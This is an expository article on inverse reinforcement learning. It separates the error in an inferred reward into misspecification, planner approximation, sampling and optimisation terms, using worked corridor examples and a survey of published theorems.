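# Separating approximation error from reward misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning

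## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell posed the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for the case where the observed behaviour is optimal. The demonstrator is the person or program that supplies the behaviour. The true reward is the reward function the demonstrator is pursuing, and the recovered reward is the one the algorithm returns.

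Inferring a reward is harder than copying the demonstrator's actions, but a reward can also guide choices in situations the demonstrator never faced. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. If the robot copies turns, it has no guidance at a junction the expert never visited. If it has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets the expert never used. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what is, to their knowledge, the largest published use of the method. Researchers fitted a route-preference function for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters, to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

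An incorrect reward can be good enough if the aim is only to imitate the expert. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm produces a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) distinguish imitation from a second aim, learning what the demonstrator actually wants. For this second aim, the reward is itself the result, so errors in it matter. They may come from the assumed link between reward and behaviour, the evidence, or the computation, and these sources are harder to tell apart than they might seem.

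### Environments, policies and planners

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an environment in which an agent makes a sequence of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

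Suppose an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells 0 to 4. A snack worth 0.5 lies one step to the side of cell 0, and the agent earns a meal worth 1 on entering cell 4. Either one ends the episode. The agent cannot wait. In cell 0 it must step aside to the snack or step right, and in cells 1, 2 and 3 it must step left or right. Every step goes where the agent intends, and the discount is 0.9.

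A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first step's reward counts in full, the second's is multiplied by 0.9, the third's by 0.81, and so on. The agent reaches the meal on the fourth step from cell 0, so the meal is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 from that cell. The snack is worth only 0.5, so an optimal agent walks past it.

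In a bigger environment nobody can read off the best policy like this, and the general method rests on the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of its neighbours:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. Value iteration solves the equation by starting with V = 0 everywhere and applying the two lines repeatedly. In the corridor, the first sweep gives cell 3 a value of 1, the second gives cell 2 a value of 0.9, and the third gives cell 1 a value of 0.81. The calculation at cell 0 does not include the meal until the fourth sweep.

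*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) defines a planner as a function that takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. Value iteration is one example. A planner is exact if it computes the policy fully and approximate if it does not.

### The inference loop

Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms run planning in a loop. The algorithm proposes a reward function, and a planner turns it into a policy. The algorithm then compares the policy's predicted behaviour with the demonstrations and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference. Planning is the inner loop because the algorithm repeats it for every candidate reward.

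The adjustment is easiest to see when the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of what happens. In the corridor, let the two features be "eats the snack" and "eats the meal", with unknown weights. Suppose the demonstrator always eats the meal, while the current weights predict the snack and the meal equally often. Ignoring the discount, the demonstrated counts are 0 snacks and 1 meal per run, and the predicted counts are 0.5 of each. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a version of the update that changes each weight in proportion to the demonstrated count minus the predicted count. This raises the meal's weight and lowers the snack's, and the planner then runs again with the new weights.

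A planner computes the predicted counts, so any error in the planner carries into their comparison with the demonstrated counts, which come directly from the data.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps a probability for every candidate reward instead of choosing one. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the demonstrations under that candidate. Computing that second probability still requires planning with the candidate.

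### Three models of the demonstrator

Predicting behaviour from a reward requires an assumption about how the demonstrator's preferences lead to actions. This assumption is called the human model, even when the demonstrator is a program. Skalse and Abate list three human models that underlie most of the field.

The first assumption is optimality, which means the demonstrator only takes actions with the largest Q(s, a). This assumption is brittle because a single suboptimal action rules out the true reward.

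Boltzmann rationality makes room for slips. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′

The number β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the demonstrator's behaviour approaches optimal. At cell 0 of the corridor, where the two values are 0.729 and 0.5, a demonstrator with β = 10 steps towards the meal about 91 per cent of the time, and one with β = 1 does so about 56 per cent of the time. Mistakes become rarer the more value they lose, which is a good part of the model's appeal.

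The third model is maximum causal entropy. Here the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices spread out:

expected sum over t of γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(sₜ)) ]

H is the entropy of the action probabilities in a state, which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and α is the weight of the bonus. The best policy for this objective has an exponential form too:

π(a | s) = exp( [Qsoft(s, a) − Vsoft(s)] / α )

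Vsoft(s) = α log Σ exp(Qsoft(s, a) / α), summed over all actions a

Qsoft follows from Vsoft just as Q follows from V. The two exponential rules look alike but make different assumptions about later choices. The Boltzmann demonstrator values each action as if all its later choices will be optimal, even though they will also be random. Under maximum causal entropy, the value already accounts for that later randomness. Rawat and Rust describe random choice as a failure to optimise under the Boltzmann rule, but as optimal behaviour under the entropy rule.

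Economists derived the same choice probabilities from a different explanation of behaviour. In the models Rust introduced in 1987, the agent always takes the best action but responds to temporary influences that the observer cannot see. Under a particular assumption about how those influences vary, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the entropy rule, so a good fit to the data does not show which explanation is true.

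When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the entropy model with α = 1 reduces to a formula for a whole trajectory ξ, that is, a complete path through the environment:

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

R(ξ) is the total reward along the path, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible path. Gleave and Toyer warn against using the formula in stochastic environments. In their example, an agent can take a shortcut that leads to a reward of 1 or a loss of 100 with equal probability, or a longer path that always leads to the reward of 1. The formula treats the agent as if it could choose the lucky outcome for a small fixed penalty, so it can predict that the agent will take the shortcut.

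None of the three models accurately describes human behaviour. Skalse and Abate say this, and doubt that anyone will write down an accurate one, except perhaps in narrow domains.

### Planning when the environment is large

The sum Z illustrates the difficulty, because the number of paths grows quickly with the step limit. In the five-cell corridor, there are eight possible paths from cell 0 with a limit of four steps, and 17,711 with a limit of twenty. Value iteration (or its soft counterpart, for the entropy model) avoids listing paths by working state by state, but it needs a table entry for every state. One sweep takes on the order of |A| × |S|² operations, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. With a million states and ten actions, one sweep for one candidate reward takes about 10¹³ operations, and many sweeps are necessary when γ is close to 1.

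Real problems are often much bigger. A robot with fourteen joint angles and speeds, each divided into only ten steps, has 10¹⁴ states. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, put the number of states in board games at around 10¹⁰⁰. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis that, for continuous problems, the worst-case computation needed for even an approximate solution grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, whatever the method. Problems with special structure can be easier.

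So the exact planner has to go, and several things can take its place.

One is sampling, because the gradient in the entropy model needs an average over the paths that the current reward makes likely, and those are hard to draw. Importance sampling draws paths from an easier distribution q and weights each one by exp(R(ξ)) / q(ξ) to correct for the mismatch. The result is right with unlimited samples but can be far off with a few hundred if q rarely produces the important paths.

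Tree search is another option when the rules of the environment are known, as in Go. It simulates continuations from the current state instead of computing a policy for all states, usually concentrating on moves that have looked promising so far. The values it assigns depend on how many continuations it has time to simulate.

A third approach replaces the table with a neural network that represents either the values or the policy, and improves it by trial and error. Training such a policy to convergence for every candidate reward would take an enormous amount of computation. Guided Cost Learning, a 2016 method that brought the entropy model to continuous robot control, trains the policy for only a few steps after each change to the reward and uses the half-trained policy as the proposal distribution q for importance sampling. Gleave and Toyer note that the policy does not need to be optimal,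 only close enough to optimal to produce good proposals.

With approximate values there is at least a bound on the damage. If a network's values miss the Bellman equation by at most some amount, Rawat and Rust show, they miss the true values by at most that amount divided by 1 − γ. That is ten times the miss at a discount of 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. (An error that raises all values equally does no harm, because it leaves the ranking of actions alone.)

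Shah and colleagues used a learned differentiable planner, the value iteration network. Its layers approximate value iteration by using a convolution to combine the values of nearby states and a pooling step to pick the best action. Because every operation has a derivative, the error in the predicted policy can be passed back through the planner, and gradient descent can adjust the reward directly. The network can also learn a demonstrator's planning habits from data, though in their experiments the network's inaccuracy reduced performance more than this flexibility improved it.

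### Three routes to a wrong reward in the corridor

Suppose first that the demonstrator takes the snack. The true reward is as given, and the demonstrator would do better to walk on, but it gives too much weight to nearby rewards. Shah and colleagues built simulated agents with this bias, which set off for a large reward but took a smaller one on the way. A learner that assumes optimal choice can explain this behaviour only by inferring that the snack is worth more than the meal is worth from cell 0. Better planning does not correct this mistake, and more demonstrations only add support to it. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A model that does not allow for bad time estimates has trouble avoiding the implausible conclusion that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them.

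Suppose the demonstrator is optimal and walks to the meal, and the learner assumes this optimality and plans exactly. The walk shows that the snack is worth less than the distant meal, but not how much less. A snack worth 0.5 fits, as does one worth zero or less. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, since every policy is then optimal. A learner that infers the snack is worthless will predict every step in this corridor correctly, but will go wrong in a corridor long enough for the snack to be the better choice.

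Finally, suppose the demonstrator is still optimal and the human model is still correct, but the learner's planner looks only three steps ahead. The meal is out of range from cell 0, so when the algorithm tries the true reward, the planner heads for the snack. This prediction contradicts the demonstrations, and the algorithm rejects the true reward. One change that removes the contradiction is to make the snack slightly unpleasant, because the planner then steps right to cell 1, where the meal is within range. The recovered reward now penalises the snack, but the demonstrations also allowed such a reward when planning was exact. Someone who sees only the recovered reward therefore cannot tell whether the planner forced the penalty or the data failed to rule it out.

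## The parts of the error in an inferred reward

In the corridor example, a biased demonstrator, too little evidence and a short-sighted planner each led to a wrong reward. In practice, all three can occur together. One can separate their effects in theory by defining intermediate rewards between the true reward and the recovered one, so that only one cause accounts for the difference between each reward and the next.

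### From the true reward to the recovered one

Write r* for the true reward, and define four others:

- r₁ is the reward that fits best if the learner has unlimited demonstrations and computes the assumed human model exactly.
- r₂ is the best fit with unlimited demonstrations once the approximate planner replaces the exact one.
- r₃ is the best fit, still with the approximate planner, to the demonstrations the learner actually has.
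- r₄ is the recovered reward, the one the optimiser has reached when it stops.

Let d be any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Then

d(r*, r₄) ≤ d(r*, r₁) + d(r₁, r₂) + d(r₂, r₃) + d(r₃, r₄)

From left to right, the terms on the right-hand side are misspecification, approximation error, statistical error and optimisation error.

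Suppose that in the corridor the learner knows the meal is worth 1 and has to infer the snack's worth, which is really 0.5, from choices at cell 0. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, as the learner assumes, but it discounts by a factor of 0.8 per step and the learner assumes 0.9. From cell 0, the meal is worth 0.8³ = 0.512 to the demonstrator, only 0.012 more than the snack, so it sets off for the meal 53 per cent of the time. The learner calculates the meal's value from cell 0 as 0.9³ = 0.729. To predict the same 53 per cent, it has to infer that the snack is worth 0.012 less than this, or 0.717.

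Suppose the planner is now a neural network that loses a tenth of the value each time it passes value back by one cell. The meal's value from cell 0 becomes (0.9 × 0.9)³ = 0.531, which lowers the inferred reward for the snack to 0.519. The learner has only 100 recorded choices, and in 60 of them the demonstrator happened to head for the meal. To match that 60 per cent, the meal's value must exceed the snack's by 0.041, which puts the snack at 0.491. The optimiser starts from zero and stops slightly early, at 0.480.

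| Reward | Snack's worth | Change | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| r* | 0.500 | | |
| r₁ | 0.717 | +0.217 | misspecification |
| r₂ | 0.519 | −0.198 | approximation |
| r₃ | 0.491 | −0.028 | sampling |
| r₄ | 0.480 | −0.011 | optimisation |

### Cancellation and order

The sizes of the four changes add up to 0.454, but the recovered reward is wrong by only 0.020. The wrong discount makes the distant meal look too valuable, the leaky network makes it look less valuable, and the two errors nearly cancel. The inequality still holds, but it gives little information about the size of the actual error and none about which cause is responsible.

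When errors cancel, removing one can increase the total error. If an engineer repairs the network and fits the reward to the same 100 choices as closely as possible, the snack's inferred reward is 0.688. The planner is now perfect, but the error is more than nine times as large as before.

The size of a term can also depend on the order in which the faults enter. The table introduces the wrong discount first and the faulty network second, and the network then moves the answer by 0.198. Suppose instead that the network comes first, while the discount is still correct. It values the meal at (0.8 × 0.9)³ = 0.373, the snack comes out at 0.361, and the network has moved the answer by 0.139. Adding the wrong discount afterwards moves it by 0.158, where before it moved it by 0.217. Both routes end at 0.519. The faults multiply each other along the corridor, so no single number is the network's contribution.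 (One could average the two orders, but that only picks a convention.)

For some algorithms, r₂ is hard to define because its definition assumes the planner is a fixed function of the reward. In Guided Cost Learning, the half-trained policy depends on all the rewards the algorithm has tried so far, so approximation error and optimisation error are hard to separate.

### The precedent in large-scale learning

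Statisticians had long split the error of a trained predictor into approximation error, which arises when the family of candidate predictors does not contain the best one, and estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), Bottou and Bousquet added optimisation error, which comes from stopping the optimiser within some tolerance of the best fit. The terms are easy to confuse here, because their "approximation error" corresponds to misspecification in the inequality above. Nothing in their scheme corresponds to the planner, because checking an ordinary predictor against an example takes no planning.

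Their three parts add up exactly because they give every predictor one score, its expected loss, and take differences between scores. We can do the same with rewards if we train a policy on each reward in the table, score it by the true reward, and subtract, but the terms can then be negative. In a corridor one cell longer, with a discount of 0.9 for both planning and scoring, the meal is worth 0.656 from cell 0. Only r₁, with its snack at 0.717, sends the agent to the snack, at a loss of 0.156. The misspecification term is therefore 0.156, the approximation term is −0.156, and the other two are zero. In the original corridor all four terms are zero, since every reward in the table leads to the meal.

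Bottou and Bousquet mainly studied how the parts trade off. When data are scarce and computing time is plentiful, one can optimise as precisely as one likes. When computing time is the limit, rough optimisation can give a better predictor because it leaves time to process more examples. In their analysis, stochastic gradient methods optimised worst but generalised best. In inverse reinforcement learning, planning also takes computing time. If that time is fixed, a more accurate planner leaves time for fewer updates to the reward, which can lower approximation error but raise optimisation error. Planning less far ahead can raise approximation error but lower statistical error.

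### Distances between classes of rewards

When only one number in the reward is unknown, subtraction gives the distance between two rewards. Comparing whole reward functions takes more care, because potential shaping can change a reward function without changing the agent's choices. It adds the discounted gain in some function of the state to the reward for each step. Suppose that function equals 10 in cell 1 of the corridor and 0 everywhere else, and the discount is 0.9. Entering cell 1 then earns an extra 9, and leaving it in either direction loses an extra 10. A loss of 10 one step later is worth exactly 9 on entry, so the agent's choices do not change. The old and new rewards differ by up to 10 when compared entry by entry, but no one could distinguish them from demonstrations in this corridor.

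A sensible distance should therefore treat the two as the same. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group all rewards that differ only by shaping into a class. The distance between two classes is the smallest difference that can be reached by adding shaping to one of the rewards. This distance still obeys the triangle inequality. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead select one member of each class by fixing the average reward in every state under a chosen policy. Distances such as EPIC also remove differences of scale.

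Which rewards belong together depends on the environment and the discount. Keep the shaped corridor reward and raise the discount to 0.95. Passing through cell 1 now earns 9 and then costs 9.5, a net loss of 0.5. That pulls the meal down from 0.857 to 0.357, and the agent takes the snack. Under the original reward it would still have walked to the meal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the general version: if a human model's predictions do not change under potential shaping, it cannot guarantee a reward that works at a different discount, however close the two discounts are. (The exception is an environment in which the agent never has to choose between less now and more later.)

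Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a more drastic example with two-state environments, where the true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Actions don't affect the next state in the first expert's environment, and in the second expert's, only one action in one state affects it slightly. The true reward with its sign reversed fits both experts almost perfectly, and the distance between its class and the true reward's class is zero or nearly zero in both environments. In a third environment, where actions do control the next state, a policy trained on the reversed reward scores about 4.81 below the best policy.

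The feasible set is the set of all rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. Under the entropy model it is a single class, so measuring between classes removes the ambiguity as long as the environment stays the same. If the learner assumes optimal choice, the set is much larger, as the corridor showed. In that case r₁ is whichever member the algorithm picks, and it can be far from r* even if the human model is correct. Calling that whole gap misspecification would attribute to the human model an error caused by missing evidence. Another intermediate reward, r₀, separates the two sources of error. It is the member of the feasible set closest to r*. The distance from r* to r₀ is misspecification, and the distance from r₀ to r₁ is ambiguity.

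In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the loss from using a recovered reward in a new environment, with a separate term for ambiguity. Their learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates. One term is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The ambiguity term comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the training environments reveal, so more demonstrations in the same environments do not reduce it. In tests on random environments with 20 states, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.182 with 100 demonstrations from one fixed environment, and 0.029 with the same number spread over ten diverse environments that the learner could choose among.

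### A theorem with separate tolerances

Most theorems in the field bound only one or two of these terms. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis of their algorithm goes further. K experts pursue the same reward in K environments. The algorithm runs the usual inference loop in all K environments at once, and estimates the predicted behaviour by sampling trajectories from the planner's policies. After T rounds it returns the average of the rewards it has tried. With high probability, the experts' total shortfall from optimal behaviour under this reward is at most

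2ε_demo + K ε_plan + 2ε_sample + 4K / √T

where ε_demo is the sampling error in the demonstrations, ε_plan is how far the planner may fall short of the best policy, and ε_sample is the sampling error in the planner's own trajectories. The last term is the price of stopping after T rounds. The paper labels ε_plan an optimisation tolerance, but in the terms used above it is approximation error, and 4K/√T is the optimisation error.

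The proof allots each of the four terms a quarter of the permitted total error. For two experts on a grid of 36 cells with four actions, a total error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formulas require about 250,000 demonstrations per expert and 102,400 rounds. Each of the 204,800 planning runs must come within 0.0125 of the best policy. These requirements are sufficient, but much weaker ones may be enough in practice.

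All this guarantees that the experts look nearly optimal under the recovered reward. Showing that the recovered reward is close to the true one takes another step, which introduces very large constants. With rewards of up to 1, a discount of 0.9 and an entropy weight of 1, the bound on the loss in a new environment contains a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million, which makes it too loose to rank the causes of an observed error.

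The main theorem assumes that the experts follow the entropy model exactly. An extension drops this assumption and adds 2K ε_mis to the total, where ε_mis measures how far the experts' behaviour departs from the model. Collecting more data does not reduce this term.

### How errors spread into the feasible set

A second group of theorems avoids choosing a single reward and follows errors into the whole feasible set. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, start from a formula for every reward that makes the demonstrator optimal:

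r(s, a) = −A(s, a) · 1[demonstrator never takes a in s] + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over s′

The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A is any non-negative penalty, V is any function of the state, and the part with V is potential shaping. Now suppose the learner has only estimates of the demonstrator's policy and of the transition probabilities, the latter written p̂. Keep V, keep the penalties on actions the demonstrator really avoids, and rebuild the reward from the estimates. The result r̂ belongs to the estimated feasible set, and subtraction gives

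|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ A(s, a) · 1[learner wrongly believes the demonstrator takes a in s] + γ |Σ (p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)) V(s′)|

Every truly feasible reward has a neighbour in the estimated set, and the distance between them splits into a policy part and a dynamics part. To remove the policy part, the learner only has to identify one action the demonstrator takes in each state. The reverse guarantee, that every estimated reward has a truly feasible neighbour, is harder to get because the learner must identify every action the demonstrator takes in each state.

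Metelli and colleagues were concerned with sampling error, but the inequality holds for any two problems, whatever makes them differ. It therefore also covers approximate planners that solve a simplified environment exactly. If a planner ignores a 5 per cent chance of slipping into a different cell, and V differs by 0.2 between the two cells, the reward for that step shifts by at most 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.009. With rewards between −1 and 1, V could in principle differ by 20, which would raise the bound to 0.9. It is harder to treat a planner that cuts its search short, or a network with irregular errors, as solving a simplified environment exactly.

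An error in the reward matters only in states the agent visits. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) extends the theorem to tasks with a fixed number of steps and weights each reward error by how often the relevant policies visit the state. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) objects to that paper's accuracy criterion. It constructs problems in which the estimated set of rewards counts as perfectly recovered under the criterion but is far from the true set, because the criterion does not properly account for the estimated dynamics.

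In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) proved that small estimation errors change the feasible set as a whole only slightly. The result requires rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the time step, and it fails under the common restriction to rewards that depend on the state alone. In their counterexample, the demonstrator picks an action that leads to a state s₊ slightly more often than to s₋, while the alternative action leads to each equally often. The demonstrator must therefore like s₊ at least as much as s₋. If the learner estimates the chosen action's probability of reaching s₊ as just below one half, the learner concludes the opposite. The feasible set then jumps by at least 1, with rewards ranging from −1 to 1, however small the estimation error. Restricting the rewards is a standard way to reduce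 ambiguity, but here it makes the statistical term discontinuous.

The statistical term also depends on whether an algorithm estimates the reward first and then plans with it, or solves both problems jointly. Hao and colleagues compare these two ways of carrying a reward from one environment to another. The two methods give the same answer with unlimited data, but with limited data, error left over from the first environment's value equation directly affects the sequential method's result, while the joint method cancels it to first order. Sampling noise in the first environment's dynamics still affects both.

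### Which terms the theorems set to zero

| Result | Misspecification | Approximation | Statistical | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues; Lindner and colleagues; Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli | zero | zero, unless the planner solves a simplified environment | bounded | zero |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | zero, or an added term | within an assumed tolerance | bounded | bounded |
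| Villin and colleagues | zero, or an added term | zero | bounded | zero |

Some analyses cover only part of the statistical error. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli's main lower bound on the number of samples assumes the demonstrator's policy is known, so it counts only the samples needed to learn the dynamics. That number alone grows with the square of the number of states. Hao and colleagues also treat the policy as known in their main analysis, and they assume that the demonstrator follows the entropy model.

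Approximation error gets the least attention, although it is the term most likely to grow as the environment gets larger. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for it by assuming a planner that stays within its error tolerance for every reward the algorithm tries. No one can take such a planner for granted in Go or robot control. Their experiments ran on the 36-cell grid. Villin and colleagues chose environments that need no approximation, the largest of them mazes with 49 states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, observed that no existing algorithm for estimating the feasible set could handle large state spaces.

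## The view that the wrong model of the human is to blame

Researchers who blame misspecification, the first term in the error of a recovered reward, start from the fact that nobody observes a reward. The data record only behaviour, so training can only improve how well an algorithm predicts actions. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans argue that if the human model is false, the reward that best predicts a person's actions may be far from the one the person has, and the algorithm may assign it very high confidence.

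Steinhardt and Evans's main example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, at a cost of 1, or wait at no cost. Finishing earns her a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with the delay. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the ninth. They gave her choices, day by day, to a Bayesian learner that assumed she was optimal apart from random noise of unknown strength. After six days of waiting, the learner assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean that Alice did not care about the task. When she worked on the ninth day, its estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had started, because it could now explain her choices only as very noisy. A second learner, which allowed for Alice giving extra weight to immediate costs, never assigned a high probability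 to her not caring.

So each day of waiting made the first learner more certain of a falsehood, and it learned almost nothing from the complete record. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, distinguishes this kind of error from overfitting, which comes from having too little data. A straight line fitted to points on a parabola depends on which stretch the points come from. A million points from one stretch determine the line very precisely, but it still misses the parabola everywhere else.

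A learner can also be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours infers that they wanted a walk. The learner makes the opposite mistake when the person knew more than the record contains. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give healthcare as a setting where missing observations can make a near-optimal expert look suboptimal. Their method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal.

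Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a small flaw in how it represents the plan may bring its accuracy below 99 per cent, and the fitting procedure then selects the model in which the person enjoys boring tasks. That model also predicts that the person will ignore a short cut to the goal.

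Steinhardt proposes judging an inference by whether its predictions hold in many different situations, which might catch such mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that this test is enough for learning values. They describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. A reward function that values smoking predicts his behaviour across many imagined situations, yet he may not value smoking at all. This claim is stronger than the one about Alice, whose case a better human model largely solved.

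A bad fit sometimes reveals that a model of the human is false. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 drives by an agent with limited attention, then fitted a reward, a noise level, a rate of random choice and a discount factor together. Even the best combination did not capture the behaviour. Alice's first six days would not reveal a false model in this way, because an agent that does not care about the task would also have waited.

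### Which departures do no harm

Not every false model misleads. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate work out exactly which ones are safe. They treat a human model as a function from rewards to policies. The learner assumes the function f, while the demonstrator really follows g. With unlimited data the learner knows the policy g(R*) exactly, where R* is the true reward, and it returns some reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). To judge the result, one first decides which rewards count as equivalent. Then f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

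- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent;
- whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), they are equivalent too, so the learner would succeed if its model were true;
- f can produce every policy that g can, so the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out;
- f and g are different.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two rewards meet the stricter standard exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, by a positive scale factor, or by moving reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average reward.

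If f meets the second condition, a departure g is safe only if it behaves as though the demonstrator had swapped its reward for an equivalent one and then followed f. Applying this to the three standard human models gives the following results.

| Assumed model | Departures that keep the optimal policies right | Departures that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none | none |
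| Boltzmann rationality | any rule that gives every action some probability and the optimal actions the most | a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | any rule that amounts to following the model with a reward that has the same optimal policies | a wrong α |

In the middle column, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wide range of demonstrator behavior. Worse mistakes need not be rarer, so long as the best action remains the most common one. But a systematic bias often makes a worse action the most common, which is why Alice and the agent that stops for the snack on its way to the meal are both outside the safe class.

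### A wrong noise level in the corridor

In the earlier corridor example, the snack is worth 0.5, the meal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. At cell 0 the demonstrator chooses once between the snack and the walk to the meal, with a Boltzmann coefficient β of 2. The learner plans exactly and is given the snack's worth, but it assumes that β is 5. It has to infer the meal's worth, m.

From cell 0 the meal is worth 0.729, which is 0.229 more than the snack. The demonstrator therefore chooses the meal with probability

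1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.229)) = 0.61

To predict the same probability with its own β, the learner needs

5 × (0.729m − 0.5) = 2 × 0.229

which gives m = 0.81. The learner expects a fairly decisive demonstrator, so it takes the hesitation as evidence that the two options are close in value. Collecting more choices does not help. After 100 of them the standard error of the estimate is about 0.056, and after 10,000 it is about 0.006, but the estimate settles on 0.81.

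The mistake is harmless in this corridor because a meal worth 0.81 is still worth 0.59 from cell 0, which is more than the snack. This agrees with the theorem that a wrong β preserves the ranking of policies. But if the meal were six or seven steps away, an agent planning with the recovered reward would take the snack when it should continue to the meal.

Much of that damage comes from holding the snack's worth fixed. If both values could vary, a snack worth 0.2 and a meal worth 0.4 would fit the choices equally well. Those are the true values multiplied by 2/5, so they give the right decision in a corridor of any length. Villin and colleagues prove more generally that, in the entropy model, a demonstrator with a different noise level behaves exactly as if it had a rescaled reward, provided the rescaled reward is among the learner's candidates. The demonstrator's loss is then at most proportional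 to the square of the relative mismatch. In the corridor the rescaled reward is not a candidate, so the learner can account for the mismatch only by changing the meal's worth.

A different kind of noise biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose the demonstrator sets off for the better option 95 per cent of the time, regardless of the difference in value. The same learner then infers that the meal is worth 1.49. It still chooses correctly in this corridor, as the middle column of the table shows, but elsewhere it would walk up to eleven steps for the meal when the true reward justifies only seven. Skalse and Abate's guarantee covers only the environment where the behaviour took place.

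### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

In the 2023 framework, two rewards are either equivalent or not, so a slight error counts the same as a severe one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the equivalence classes with a distance called STARC. To compute it, they remove shaping and the spread of reward over outcomes, scale each resulting reward to length 1, and halve the straight-line distance between the two. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Nearly all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. A human model is ε-robust if it meets the same four conditions with "equivalent" replaced by "at most ε apart".

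Their first main result concerns demonstrators whose policy always stays close to what the learner's model predicts. However small the deviation, no continuous human model, including the Boltzmann and entropy models, can guarantee a distance below 1. One reason is that people with very weak preferences act almost at random. If β is 5 and two options differ in value by 0.001, the demonstrator picks the better one 50.1 per cent of the time. If the preference were reversed, they would pick that same option 49.9 per cent of the time, so a tiny change in behaviour reverses the inferred reward.

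Skalse and Abate agree that this example alone is not very worrying, since few people have such weak preferences. But requiring rewards to be large does not remove the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which does not affect choices.

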